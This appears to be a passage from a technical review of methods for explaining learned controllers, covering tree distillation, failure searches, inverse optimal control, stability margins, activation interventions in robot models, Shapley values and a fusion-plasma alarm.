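In the same study, people who saw the full explanation answered 77.4% of questions about the safer controllers correctly, although the graphs predicted only about a third of those controllers' actions. The questions were coarser than predicting individual actions, such as whether the controller would reach the goal safely. Participants had also watched videos of it succeeding and failing, so a good score from users is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful.

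### A tree that balances a pole

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (Al-Tamari and Kadour, 2026) describes a master's seminar project at the German university RPTU Kaiserslautern-Landau. The project uses a simulated toy problem, but a reader can follow every stage. A cart moves along a track with a pole hinged on top, and the controller pushes the cart with a force between −3 and 3. The controller measures the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle $\theta$ from upright and its angular velocity $\omega$. A run ends when the pole leans by more than 0.2095 radians (12 degrees), or after 1,000 steps.

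Al-Tamari and Kadour trained the teacher, a network with two layers of 256 units, using TD3, a reinforcement-learning algorithm for continuous actions that uses two critics to avoid overestimating returns. The teacher completed every test run. They then recorded it while adding random noise to its actions, so that the data would include recoveries from near-failures, and fitted a tree at most seven questions deep. They describe VIPER's loop but did not use it. The noise produces some states that a perfect run would lack, but these may not be the states that the tree's own mistakes lead to.

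The tree completed all 50 runs, but a controller with a 2% failure rate would also do so about a third of the time. Al-Tamari and Kadour name two measures of agreement on actions, mean squared error and $R^2$, but give no values for them in the text.

Comparing returns would not have revealed one clear difference between the tree and the network. When the pole is nearly upright, the network's force shrinks smoothly as the lean decreases. A tree of depth seven has at most 128 leaves, each with one fixed force. It therefore pushes slightly too hard, the pole swings past upright, and the tree pushes back. Al-Tamari and Kadour found that the force switched direction rapidly and the pole never came to rest. They acknowledge that this could severely wear real hardware.

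They also report that the tree's boundaries run diagonally across a map of angle and angular velocity, which makes physical sense, since a pole that leans right but is already swinging back needs less of a push. However, they had given the tree an extra input, which they called "Pole Urgency":

$$P = \theta + K_d\,\omega.$$

Any test of the form "is $P$ below $c$?" produces a diagonal line on that map, with a slope set by $K_d$. The tree could have ignored $P$, so its use of $P$ is mild evidence that the combination helps it imitate the network. But the diagonal shape was partly built in, so its agreement with control theory is partly circular.

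The stability result contradicts itself. According to the text, the pole oscillates between about ±0.5 radians, and this proves stability because the deviation stays within ±0.209 radians. A pole at 0.5 radians leans by 29 degrees, which would have ended the run. The conflict would disappear if 0.5 were a misprint for 0.05, but that is a guess. Even with a corrected number, 50 simulated runs could not prove that the pole always stays within bounds, only that it did in those runs.

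### Persistent bad trajectories

Average return can hide failures, so finding them requires a deliberate search. In *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023) searched for failures in two standard problems: swinging up a pendulum and holding it upright, and doing the same with a pole on a moving cart. They trained a deep network with TD3, fitted formulas and a much smaller network to its behaviour, and then tuned the constants in the formulas to raise the return.

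Without the tuning, the formula was a very poor pendulum controller, with a mean return of −1,061 against −149 for the deep network (zero is the maximum). One tuned version reached −165. Because the tuning rewarded performance and no longer compared the formula with the network, a good tuned formula may be a less faithful explanation than its origin suggests. With $a$ for the torque and rounded constants, it reads

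$$a = -(8.39\sin\theta + 2.09\,\omega)\cos\theta + 0.24\sin\theta.$$

Near upright, this is roughly $-8.2\,(\theta + 0.26\,\omega)$, the same kind of combination that Al-Tamari and Kadour supplied by hand. Because it appeared here without anyone supplying it, it is better evidence that such a combination is useful for balancing.

Cyranka and colleagues first tested whether the controllers still worked when the simulator changed slightly. The training simulator and the "explicit" version approximate the same physics, and both advance the pendulum in short time steps of 0.05 s. At each step, the training version updates the velocity and then moves the pendulum at the new velocity, while the explicit version moves it at the old one.

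| Pendulum controller | Mean return, training simulator | Mean return, explicit simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network | −149 | −138 |
| Small network (10 units) | −157 | −304 |
| Tuned formula | −165 | −659 |
| Formula from earlier work | −150 | −703 |

On the training simulator, the four are almost indistinguishable. On the other one, the formulas do four to five times worse.

To find out why, Cyranka and colleagues ran an evolutionary search for the starting states that led to the worst runs. They looked for persistent solutions, in which the plant stays at least a set distance from the desired state for the whole run, and for periodic orbits, which repeat forever. They then tried to prove each one was real using interval arithmetic, which carries guaranteed bounds on the rounding error through the calculation so that rounding cannot create a false orbit.

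The formula from earlier work brought the pendulum upright from all 100 simulated starts on the training simulator, but Cyranka and colleagues proved that at time steps of 0.01 s and below, the pendulum can enter such an orbit and rotate forever. In the extended version of the paper, they list an orbit of 398 steps of 0.005 s, or about one full turn every two seconds. Shorter steps approximate the continuous physics more closely, so the formula's success seems to have depended on a coarse simulation. Another tuned formula had a periodic orbit even on the simulator used to train it.

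In the study's worst pendulum run, one of the fitted formulas scored −9,869.6 over 1,000 steps, while the deep network's worst score was −426.4. The formula's score equals $-1000\,\pi^2$, which is what a pendulum gets for hanging straight down throughout. In that position both $\sin\theta$ and $\omega$ are zero, so the formula applies no torque and the pendulum stays still. A real pendulum would soon leave that position, because the formula amplifies any small swing. The endless rotations are more worrying, since Cyranka and colleagues report that the orbits they proved to exist are stable.

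For the pendulum, the simpler substitutes had more bad trajectories. The search found no stable periodic orbit for the deep network and many for the formulas, with the small network in between. For the cart and pole, the averages follow the same order, but the order of the worst scores depends on the simulation settings. With the training simulator's method and step, the lowest score was 226.5 for the deep network, −521 for a small network with 25 units, and −29,878 for the formula. With a different method and half the step, the lowest score was −11,204 for the formula, −396,075 for the deep network, and −798,442 for the small network. Cyranka and colleagues conclude that robustness grows with the number of parameters, but two toy problems and a handful of controllers are weak evidence for a general rule. Also, a search that finds no bad trajectories doesn't prove that a controller has none.

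Later work gives further reason not to treat the original network as the safe reference. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measured Lyapunov exponents, which describe how fast two runs with nearly identical starts drift apart. A positive largest exponent is a sign of chaos. Some simple systems under the deep controller Dreamer V3 had positive exponents. Instead of settling, they kept circling irregularly within a region of high reward. Their return was good, but a tiny change in the starting state eventually produced a very different run.

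### Installing the substitute

Rudin's objection to explaining opaque models suggests a way around all these difficulties, which is to replace the network with the tree if the tree works. The tree's faithfulness to the network then no longer matters. Bastani and colleagues designed VIPER for this use. They wanted controllers that existing tools could verify, and needed the network only to train the tree.

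The simplified Pong game is the strongest example for this reply. Once Z3 found the losing position, Bastani and colleagues could see which part of the tree was responsible. They added one question at the top to give a safer action in that position, ran the check again and proved in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses. The repaired tree is a better controller than the network because, despite the network's perfect record over 50 games, they could not know whether it had other losing positions.

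For harder tasks, the tree may be too large to read. VIPER's tree for half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, had 9,757 nodes and still scored slightly lower than the network, 4,014 against 4,189. Trees cannot imitate some networks, and *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that trees trained to do so perform poorly.

Another limitation is that each leaf of the tree applies a fixed force. In *Polytopic Trees for Verification of Learning-Based Controllers*, Sadraddini, Shen and Bastani (2019) studied a pendulum beside a springy wall and computed the states from which VIPER trees would or would not bring it to a goal region. The trees handled the wall well but did badly at negative angles and low speeds, where a few fixed torques could not produce the necessary manoeuvre. The teacher network was too large for the method, so the analysis could not show whether it shared this weakness. The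 results are useful to someone who installs one of these trees, but someone who wants to understand the network learns only about a different controller.

Leaves that contain a small linear formula instead of a fixed force can avoid some of this. Bastani and colleagues used them to balance a pole on a cart after finding that neither their first tree nor its teacher was stable. Both had earned a perfect return, which only required keeping the pole from falling. The new tree had only three nodes, and they verified that it was stable near upright under an approximation of the physics. But they also had to replace the teacher with a conventional controller that needs a model of the plant.

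Installing a substitute also means repeating the safety tests, because results for the network don't carry over. For example, the network that brakes at $d^*(v) + 5$ increases its braking gap from 74.3 m at 26 m/s to 95 m at 30 m/s. A tree that treats this speed range as a single band and uses the middle value, 84.7 m, brakes 5.3 m too late at 30 m/s and hits the obstacle at 8 m/s, while the network stops in time. An engineer can prevent this by giving the whole band the highest value, 95 m. The tree is then safe but overcautious, and it explains the network poorly because it brakes 20.7 m earlier than the network at 26 m/s.

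## Explaining a controller by its objective or its internal signals

A tree or formula that imitates a network shows what the network does in each state, but not the trade-off behind those actions, such as how much effort the controller uses to stop a metre closer to the right place. Engineers can try to recover that trade-off with inverse optimal control. They observe the controller's actions, search for a cost function for which those actions would be optimal, and use that function as the explanation.

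Engineers usually know the reward they trained a controller with, but training rarely finds the best policy for that reward. A network trained with a heavy penalty for collisions can still brake as though the penalty were small. Inferring an objective is therefore useful because it describes the trained network rather than the engineers' intentions.

### The linear quadratic regulator

Most of the theory concerns the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a controller for a linear plant $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t$ that minimises

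$$\sum_t \left(x_t^\top Q x_t + u_t^\top R u_t\right).$$

The matrix $Q$ sets the price of being away from the desired state, and $R$ sets the price of acting. Recht (2018), in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, gives the solution for an endless run. The best action is $u_t = -Kx_t$, where the gain $K$ is

$$K = (R + B^\top M B)^{-1}B^\top M A$$

and $M$ solves the Riccati equation,

$$M = Q + A^\top M A - A^\top M B\,(R + B^\top M B)^{-1}B^\top M A.$$

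Suppose the constructed vehicle is $x$ metres from a parking mark and creeping towards it. Once a second it moves by $u$ metres, so $x' = x + u$. Let the state weight be $q = 0.5$ and the action weight $r = 1$. The Riccati equation reduces to $m^2 = q(r + m)$, which gives $m = 1$, and the gain is $k = m/(r+m) = 0.5$. The vehicle therefore covers half the remaining distance every second. Starting one metre away, this gives the minimum objective value, 1. Covering the whole metre at once would give 1.5, and covering a quarter of the remaining distance each second would give about 1.29.

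The inverse step starts from the behaviour. An observer who sees the vehicle halve its distance each second knows that $k = 0.5$. Solving the same equations for the weights gives

$$\frac{q}{r} = \frac{k^2}{1-k} = 0.5.$$

If she sets $r = 1$, she recovers $q = 0.5$. But $q = 5$ and $r = 10$ give $m = 10$ and the same gain of 0.5, so she can identify only the ratio $q/r$ from the behaviour.

Some controllers have no such explanation because no LQR cost makes them optimal. With a gain of 1.5, for example, the vehicle overshoots the mark by half the remaining distance every second. It still converges, but the formula gives $q/r = -4.5$, a cost that rewards being away from the mark.

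This result depends on the form of cost that the observer allows. If she permits a term that multiplies $x$ by $u$, she can choose the cost $(u + 1.5x)^2$, which is zero for exactly this controller. The same method makes every linear controller optimal for some cost. An objective is therefore informative only if the observer has ruled out some forms of cost in advance.

For plants with more states, Palan, McCauley and colleagues (2020) describe a general test in *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint*. Given the plant and the gain, a solver searches for permissible weights. If none exist, the controller is not optimal for any LQR cost. They trace the question to a 1964 paper by the control theorist Rudolf Kalman. They also used the condition to fit controllers to a few demonstrations, accepting only gains that are optimal for some cost. *On Imitation Learning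 of Linear Control Policies* (2021) warns that this can bias the fit if the demonstrator was not optimal for any such cost. Inferring an objective from a network's actions carries the same risk.

### One controller, many objectives

With more than one state, even the ratios of the weights may be impossible to identify. Suppose the parking vehicle now sets its acceleration, $u = -k_1x - k_2v$, in continuous time. The cost has weights $q_1$ on $x^2$, $q_2$ on $v^2$, $q_{12}$ on $2xv$ and 1 on $u^2$. The optimal gains are

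$$k_1 = \sqrt{q_1}, \qquad k_2 = \sqrt{q_2 + 2k_1}.$$

The coupling weight $q_{12}$ does not affect either gain. A vehicle with $k_1 = 1$ and $k_2 = 2$ is optimal for $q_1 = 1$, $q_2 = 2$ and any $q_{12}$ between −1.41 and 1.41. The cost function with $q_{12} = 0$ treats position and speed separately, while others in this range couple them strongly. They all produce the same driving, so driving data cannot distinguish them.

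*Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) studies controllers that plan a fixed number of steps ahead, take only the first action and then plan again. For a purely quadratic cost with $n$ states and $m$ actions, the gain contains $mn$ numbers, so observers cannot identify more than $mn$ unknown weights. With two states and one action, they can identify at most two weights, but the state-cost matrix $Q$ alone has three. Longer recordings don't necessarily help, because further exact observations add nothing once the observed states span the state space. *Inverse Optimal Control for Linear Quadratic Problem with Poisson Jumps* (2026) reports the same ambiguity in simulation, where both of its algorithms reproduced the target gain with weights that could differ from the true ones.

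An engineer can sometimes predict a controller's actions perfectly while being wrong about what it optimises. Jin and colleagues proved that, if the plant is linear and the planning horizon does not change, all objectives consistent with the observations predict the same action at any state that is a linear combination of the observed ones.

### Recovering weights that are already known

*eXplainable AI for data driven control* (Porcari, Materassi and Formentin, 2025) proposes explaining opaque controllers by inverse optimal control. The method is to record runs near an operating point, fit a linear model of the plant there, and search for the weights $Q$ and $R$ whose LQR trajectories come closest to the recorded ones. Feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to an action, whereas this method estimates how heavily each error and each action is penalized over time.

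They tested the method on model predictive controllers, which plan ahead and replan at every step. They had set the controllers' weights themselves, so they had a correct answer to compare the method's output with. But none of the controllers was learned, so the results are only indirect evidence about neural networks.

The first plant was linear, with two states and two actions. The data for each planning horizon consisted of 30 runs of 30 steps with slight measurement noise.

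| | First state | Second state | Coupling | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Recovered, 10-step horizon | 0.265 | 0.112 | 0.015 | 0.988 and 1.012 |
| Recovered, 5-step horizon | 0.014 | 0.041 | −0.02 | 1.06 and 0.949 |

With the ten-step horizon, the recovered weights are close to the true ones. With five steps, the recovered state weights are far too small and their order is reversed. Porcari and colleagues interpret this as a finding about the controller, which acts less aggressively with the shorter horizon. At that horizon, an LQR with the recovered weights follows the controller's trajectories more closely than an LQR with the true weights.

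This is a reasonable description of the behaviour, but it would mislead a designer who wanted to repair the controller. She would conclude that somebody had set the weights badly, although the weights were the same in both experiments and only the horizon had changed.

Jin and colleagues help explain the mismatch. An inverse method that treats a recording as one long plan expects the gain to change as the end of the plan approaches, but a controller that replans at every step always applies the first gain of a new plan. In their simulation, such a method could not fit a replanning controller exactly, even without noise. They compared it with their own method, which accounts for replanning, and with copying the gain. All three learned from eight recorded actions by a controller with a ten-step horizon. They then changed the horizon and tested how well each method predicted the controller's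 actions in 1,000 new states.

| Mean prediction error | 4 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps, noisy data | 2 steps, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied gain | 0.70 | 1.86 | 0.68 | 1.84 |
| Objective, one long plan | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Objective, with replanning | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.35 |

Changing the horizon is an intervention, and both objectives predicted its effect much better than the copied gain did. This is the best argument for explaining a controller by its objective. It is less clear which objective is better, because noise almost removed the difference between them. The long-plan method even improved with noisy data, which may be an accident of having only eight observations.

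The second plant Porcari and colleagues studied was a pendulum controlled by torque. Its controller planned only 0.1 s ahead, in five steps of 0.02 s. They recorded 30 runs near the upright position and 30 near the horizontal. They fixed the torque weight at 1 and solved the inverse problem both with and without a coupling weight.

| | Angle | Angular velocity | Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights, both positions | 1,000 | 100 | 0 |
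| Upright, coupling allowed | 11.7 | 28.3 | 18.2 |
| Upright, no coupling | 63.9 | 49.0 | – |
| Horizontal, coupling allowed | 12.9 | 19.2 | 12.4 |
| Horizontal, no coupling | 29.1 | 19.6 | – |

The version with coupling followed the recorded runs more closely near upright. Porcari and colleagues take this to suggest that the controller accounts for interactions between angle and velocity. That conclusion is doubtful, because the true cost has no coupling and a gain of two numbers cannot determine three weights. In continuous time, the coupling weight has no effect on the gain of a linearised pendulum, just as it had none for the parking vehicle. The two versions also differ in whether angle or velocity has the larger weight.

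The upright result is also odd because the product of its two main weights almost exactly equals the square of the coupling weight. The cost therefore penalises only one combination, roughly $\theta + 1.56\,\omega$. The search ended at the edge of the permitted range, which often means the assumed form of the cost doesn't fit.

Both versions weight angular velocity more heavily near upright than near horizontal, but only the version without coupling does the same for angle. Porcari and colleagues describe the weights as larger near upright in general, and attribute this to the greater torque needed to hold a pendulum horizontal. But the controller's cost counted only departures from the torque that would hold the pendulum still, and its weights were identical in both positions. The difference must come from the plant and the short horizon. The recovered cost therefore describes the closed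 loop near one angle, and may not apply to the same controller on another plant.

### How control theory can refute an objective

Someone who claims that a network behaves like an LQR is also making a claim about how it responds to disturbances, and engineers can test that on the running machine. Suppose a single-action controller works in continuous time and measures the full state. The engineer adds a small sine wave of frequency $\omega$ to the action. The plant responds and the controller reacts to the response. Let $L(j\omega)$ be the loop's frequency response, which describes how strongly and with what delay the signal returns after one trip through plant and controller. The total action is then the injected sine divided by $1 + L(j\omega)$. Kalman's return-difference inequality requires

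$$|1 + L(j\omega)| \ge 1 \quad\text{at every frequency}.$$

In other words, the controller's reaction never makes the injected sine larger. The inequality follows from the continuous-time Riccati equation, which can be rearranged into

$$|1 + L(j\omega)|^2 = 1 + \tfrac{1}{r}\,G(j\omega)^*\,Q\,G(j\omega), \qquad G(j\omega) = (j\omega I - A)^{-1}B.$$

The last term cannot be negative, because $Q$ never rewards a deviation.

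The parking vehicle with $k_1 = 1$ and $k_2 = 1$ is stable and comes to rest at the mark. But at 1.41 radians per second, $|1 + L|$ is 0.87, so a sine wave of that frequency added to the acceleration command comes out 15% larger. The explanation "it balances position error and speed against effort" is therefore false for every choice of quadratic weights. The same conclusion follows from the formulas for the gains, which would require $q_2 = -1$, a reward for speed.

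Confirming or refuting a quadratic objective doesn't show whether the vehicle is safe, because a quadratic cost contains no forbidden states. Starting at rest 10 m from the mark, this vehicle overshoots it by 1.6 m. Raising $k_2$ to 1.42 satisfies the inequality and reduces the overshoot to about 0.4 m, but both versions would hit a wall 0.2 m beyond the mark.

An LQR has guaranteed stability margins, the amounts by which the loop can differ from the model before it becomes unstable. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, cites them as 6 dB of gain and 60 degrees of phase. The loop stays stable if the strength of the action falls by up to half or rises without limit, or if the loop adds a lag of up to a sixth of a cycle at the frequencies where the returning signal is as strong as the original. Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Control System Design*, add the condition that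 the cost has no term multiplying state by action, the same kind of term that could make any linear controller optimal.

These margins change if the controller acts in steps, as a network on a computer does. Postlethwaite (2000), in an email about the robustness of LQR controllers, explained that the margins of sampled designs approach the continuous ones as the sampling rate increases. The first parking vehicle, with its gain of 0.5 once a second, is optimal by construction, but $|1 + L|$ falls to 0.75 at the highest frequency it can register. With four times the gain, it would jump back and forth across the mark forever. An engineer who applied the continuous test to the vehicle at its original gain would reject a true explanation. The discrete version of the inequality has a lower bound, $\sqrt{r/(r+m)}$, which is 0.71 here.

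The other condition, that the controller measures the full state, fails for most machines. A camera doesn't measure speed, for example, so the controller has to estimate it from noisy images. The linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) regulator uses a Kalman filter to estimate the state from noisy measurements, then applies the LQR gain to the estimate. Doyle proved that no margins remain guaranteed after this change, using a counterexample with two states, one action and one measurement.

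Adding the filter can severely reduce robustness. *doyle counterexample*, a numerical note on Doyle's example, gives the LQR a phase margin of 61.8 degrees. With the filter, the margin is 9 degrees, and the loop becomes unstable if the gain rises by 6% or falls by 8%. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) reports that a gain increase of 0.07% destabilizes the loop in a discrete-time version.

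Doyle's result weakens the test for a network that works from camera images. A loop that violates the inequality may still be minimising a quadratic cost using an estimated state, and showing that it minimises such a cost no longer guarantees any margin. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (2026) shows that learning to control fragile plants like Doyle's requires a lot of data, and that giving the controller a history of past measurements, a common remedy, does not remove the difficulty.

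### Probes and interventions

Inverse optimal control uses only the network's inputs and outputs. But an engineer who has the weights can also record the network's activations, the numbers its units produce for a given input. She can then train a probe, a small and often linear model, to predict a physical quantity from those activations. If the probe predicts well on new data, the activations contain information about the quantity.

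The network may not use that information. Suppose the brake engineer trains a probe on the two-second network, using recordings at 10 to 15 m/s, and finds that it predicts the stopping distance $d^*(v)$ to within 0.3 m. This does not establish her theory that the network calculates its stopping distance. Over that range $d^*$ is almost a straight line, so the probe could get the same result by rescaling the speed from a network that only passes it along. Over the full range up to 30 m/s, the best straight line is wrong by as much as 9.4 m, so recordings at more speeds would have revealed the problem. A more flexible probe could also square the speed itself, so even a perfect prediction would not show that the network had done the calculation.

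An intervention tests whether the network uses its internal speed signal. The engineer leaves the measured speed at 10 m/s but sets the signal to the value it normally has at 20 m/s. If the network still brakes at 20 m, it doesn't rely on that signal. If it now brakes at 40 m, the signal controls the decision through the two-second rule. That result would also refute the engineer's own theory, which predicts 48.3 m. However, interventions can produce combinations of activations that never occur in normal operation, and the network may respond to them in ways it otherwise wouldn't.

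Large networks have too many units to test one by one. Moon (2025), in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, borrows from control theory to choose among them. He treats the hidden activations as a state and linearises the network around one input. If $B$ contains the sensitivities of the hidden units to the input, and $C$ those of the output to the hidden units, then

$$W_C = BB^\top, \qquad W_O = C^\top C.$$

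The diagonal of $W_C$ shows how strongly the input moves each unit (controllability), and the diagonal of $W_O$ shows how strongly each unit moves the output (observability). The eigenvectors of $W_CW_O$ are directions in the hidden state, ranked by the square roots of their eigenvalues, which are called Hankel singular values. Moon scores each unit by its share in the highest-ranked directions.

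He tried this on two toy networks, with four and six hidden units, neither of which controlled a plant. In the first, which has one input and one output, the unit with the highest score (0.191) has an observability of zero, because $C$ counts only the direct effect of the last hidden layer. The scores in this example are exactly proportional to controllability, so they measure how much each unit moves when the input changes. A unit could rank first without affecting the output, and an engineer would still need to intervene on it to check whether it does.

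Such a ranking applies only near the input where it was computed. When Moon moved the second network's input to a region where the units barely respond, the largest Hankel singular value fell from 0.198 to 0.060 and other units became dominant. In the braking network, the units that dominate at 10 m/s might therefore differ from those that dominate at 30 m/s.

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, did carry out interventions, on much larger networks that control robot arms. These models take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Part of each layer adds up fixed vectors $w_i$, each multiplied by an activation $f_i(x)$ that depends on the input:

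$$\text{output} = \sum_i f_i(x)\,w_i.$$

Häon and colleagues looked up which words in the model's vocabulary each vector favours most, instead of training a probe. They grouped vectors whose words suggested "slow", "fast", "low", "high" or "up", and replaced the activations $f_i(x)$ in a group with a constant as the model ran.

The simulation experiments used OpenVLA, a model with seven billion parameters, on ten tasks with ten runs each. The arm moved 27.73% further per step on average with the "fast" group than with the "slow" group, and up to 148.54% further in some configurations. All the effects were statistically significant, though some were very small. Activating the "up" group in the late layers moved the arm further than activating it in the early layers (0.086 against 0.007).

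They then tested a physical arm controlled by a second model, π0-FAST, fine-tuned on their own recordings. The "low" group produced the lowest paths and the "slow" group the slowest movements. The "high" and "fast" groups had little effect. Activating random vectors also had little effect, which is good evidence that the choice of vectors mattered. Adding words such as "low" to the instruction worked less well than activating the vectors.

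The speed result is weaker than it sounds because the arm carried out only the unmodified model's actions. Häon and colleagues computed every variant's action at each step so that they could compare the variants fairly. The "slow" variant proposed smaller movements but never had to deal with the states they would have led to. In the height test, each variant controlled the arm.

Häon and colleagues also warn that a group can mix different behaviours, such as "slow and careful" and "slow and stuck". An operator who activated "slow" near a person might get either behaviour. They add that a vector's meaning can shift between models and tasks.

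In 2025, they described their work as the first attempt to apply these techniques from language models to large robot models, and they found relatively little earlier work on interpreting networks in robotics. Their tasks were picking up objects and putting them down, and the physical tests used toys. Neither they nor Moon compared an internal signal with a known limit. "Slow" has no units, so it can't be compared with a stopping distance. For the braking vehicle, an engineer would have to find a signal for speed in metres per second, change it by a known amount, and measure how many metres earlier or later the network brakes.

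## Shapley values and a test in a fusion experiment

If an engineer cannot find a network's internal speed signal, she can still change the speed at the input and see how the output changes. When a network has many inputs, the effect of changing one depends on the values of the others, so she needs a rule for dividing credit for the output among them. The most widely used rule is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to share a team's winnings among its members. The machine-learning version is usually called SHAP.

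### Dividing an output among the inputs

Suppose a network predicts the probability of a fault from two inputs, A and B. The probability is 0.10 with neither input present, 0.30 with only A, 0.20 with only B and 0.60 with both. If A is added first, it raises the output from 0.10 to 0.30, a gain of 0.20. If it is added second, it raises the output from 0.20 to 0.60, a gain of 0.40. The Shapley value of A is the average of these two gains, 0.30. For B the gains are 0.10 and 0.30, so its Shapley value is 0.20. The two values add up to 0.50, the full change from 0.10 to 0.60.

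With more inputs, the rule averages over every order in which they could arrive. With $n$ inputs there are $n!$ orders, and input $j$ receives

$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\sigma}\Big[v\big(B_\sigma \cup \{j\}\big) - v\big(B_\sigma\big)\Big].$$

Here $\sigma$ runs through the orders, $B_\sigma$ is the group of inputs that come before $j$ in that order, and $v$ is the network's output when it has only the inputs in the brackets. Ten inputs can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, so for large networks programs estimate the average from a sample of orders.

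Shapley values add up to the total change in output for any network, so a correct sum is no evidence that the network is sound. They also don't predict the effect of changing one input. Removing A from the full state above lowers the output by 0.40, although A's Shapley value is 0.30.

### Background data and correlated inputs

A network cannot run with an input missing, so the program replaces an "absent" input with values from a set of reference cases, called the background. The Shapley values then explain how the present case differs from the background, so a different background can give a different explanation.

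At 20 m/s with a gap of 38 m, the two-second braking network brakes because the gap is less than 40 m (two seconds at 20 m/s). Its output is 1 for braking and 0 for not braking, and the background is a single case in which the network does not brake.

| Background case | Credit to speed | Credit to gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s, gap 100 m | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 25 m/s, gap 100 m | 0 | 1 |
| 10 m/s, gap 30 m | 1 | 0 |

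All three rows are correct for the same network in the same state. None of them contains the rule $d < 2v$, and an assessor could not tell from any of them that the network has braked too late to stop.

Correlated inputs cause a second difficulty. The network discussed earlier computes its braking gap from the speed limit on a map and ignores the measured speed. In one example, half the recordings are at 10 m/s and half at 20 m/s, and the driver always drove exactly at the limit. The network's braking gap is 18.3 m in the first half and 48.3 m in the second, so the gap at 20 m/s is 15 m above the average. If the program fills in absent inputs independently of the others, it correctly attributes all 15 m to the speed limit and none to the measured speed. But it has to run the network on combinations that never occurred, such as a measured speed of 20 m/s with a limit of 10 m/s, and the network's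 output there may be erratic.

The program could instead fill in only values that occurred together with the inputs already present. The measured speed then reveals the limit, and each input receives 7.5 m. The engineer would conclude that the network relies on measured speed as much as on the map, although it doesn't use measured speed.

### An alarm for tearing modes

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. The field lines lie on nested surfaces. In a tearing mode, one surface tears and its field lines reconnect into islands, which let heat escape. In *Preemptive ECCD stabilization of NTMs through machine learning on DIII-D*, Rothstein, Farre Kaga and colleagues warn that tearing modes can lead to violent disruptions that damage the machine. Operators can prevent these modes by aiming microwave beams at the vulnerable surface to drive an electric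 current there, but doing this continuously takes more power than necessary. The group therefore wanted an alarm that would re-aim the beams only when a mode was likely.

In *Interpreting AI for fusion*, Farre-Kaga, Rothstein and colleagues (2026) trained the alarm on 6,050 past runs, called shots, of the American tokamak DIII-D. Of these, 1,476 contained tearing modes. They sampled each shot every 20 ms and counted a tearing mode when magnetic fluctuations stayed above 12 gauss for 50 ms. They left the fluctuation signals out of the network's inputs because those signals defined the labels, and the network might have relied on them too heavily.

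Of the network's 42 inputs, 28 summarise seven profiles, which are curves of quantities such as temperature, density and rotation from the centre of the plasma to its edge. The other 14 are single numbers, including heating power, plasma current and plasma shape. The output is the probability that a mode will begin within the next second. The method, survival regression, comes from medical statistics, where the event being predicted is a patient's death. It suits shots that end without a mode, because their data show only that no mode began before the shot ended.

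The alarm's AUROC was 0.85, which is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen case with a mode higher than one without. Random guessing would give 0.5. With the alarm threshold at 0.2, most correct warnings came more than 500 ms before the mode. Farre-Kaga and colleagues counted a warning less than 100 ms ahead as a miss, because the beams could not have acted in time. They also kept all the data from a shot in the same group (training, validation or test), so that nearly identical moments in different groups could not inflate the AUROC.

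### Eleven shots

The experiment used a high-performance type of plasma that tearing modes often spoil. The three available microwave sources had alarm thresholds of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. According to *Active Tearing Mode Avoidance with Machine Learning Controllers*, by Rothstein, Seo and colleagues, each source aimed at the vulnerable surface when the predicted probability of a tearing mode was above its threshold, and otherwise drove current elsewhere to maintain the plasma's performance. Only the prediction was learned, and a fixed rule turned it into an action.

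| Shots | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 199597–199599 | Unstable plasma | Modes correctly predicted |
| 199600–199601 | Extra microwave heating | Stability correctly predicted |
| 199602–199603 | Lower plasma current | Prediction failed |
| 199604 | Not described | – |
| 199605–199607 | Unstable plasma, beams re-aimed | Modes predicted, none occurred |

Farre-Kaga and colleagues report a success rate of 82%, or nine shots out of eleven, so they must have counted shot 199604 as a success. Even if the shots were independent, nine successes in eleven would be compatible with a true rate from about 48% to 98%.

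The two failures had the same cause. At lower plasma current, a different instability, with a pattern that repeats three times around the machine, triggered the tearing mode. This instability barely changes the profiles, so it did not show up in the network's inputs. The magnetic fluctuation signals would have shown it, but the group had left them out. Farre-Kaga and colleagues suggest adding such information to future models.

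Shapley values could not have revealed this weakness, because they divide a network's output only among its inputs. If the cause of an accident is missing from those inputs, the values still add up correctly.

The last three shots are evidence for the alarm and beam re-aiming as a combined system. When a predicted mode never appears, the alarm may have been false, but a mode did appear in the reference shot, 199597, which had the same conditions without re-aiming. If the next two shots were also comparable, then three shots without the intervention had modes and three shots with it did not. If the group had assigned the intervention to three of the six shots at random, a split this clean would arise by chance once in 20 times. However, they ran the controlled shots last, so a gradual change in the machine over the session could also have contributed.

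### Which network the explanation described

According to the paper's abstract, the experiment validated the framework for interpreting the network. The experiment tested the alarm, but the Shapley values in the paper's profile analysis describe a different network, which never controlled the beams.

Farre-Kaga and colleagues trained this second network on the same shots but gave it only the seven profiles, each as 33 points. Its AUROC was 0.82, and its probabilities for the same shots differed slightly from the original network's. They made the change to study how the profiles affect stability. In the original network, heating power, some shape parameters and a measure of overall plasma pressure had consistently large Shapley values, which made the effects of the profiles hard to see. An explanation of why the alarm re-aimed a beam, however, must include those large values.

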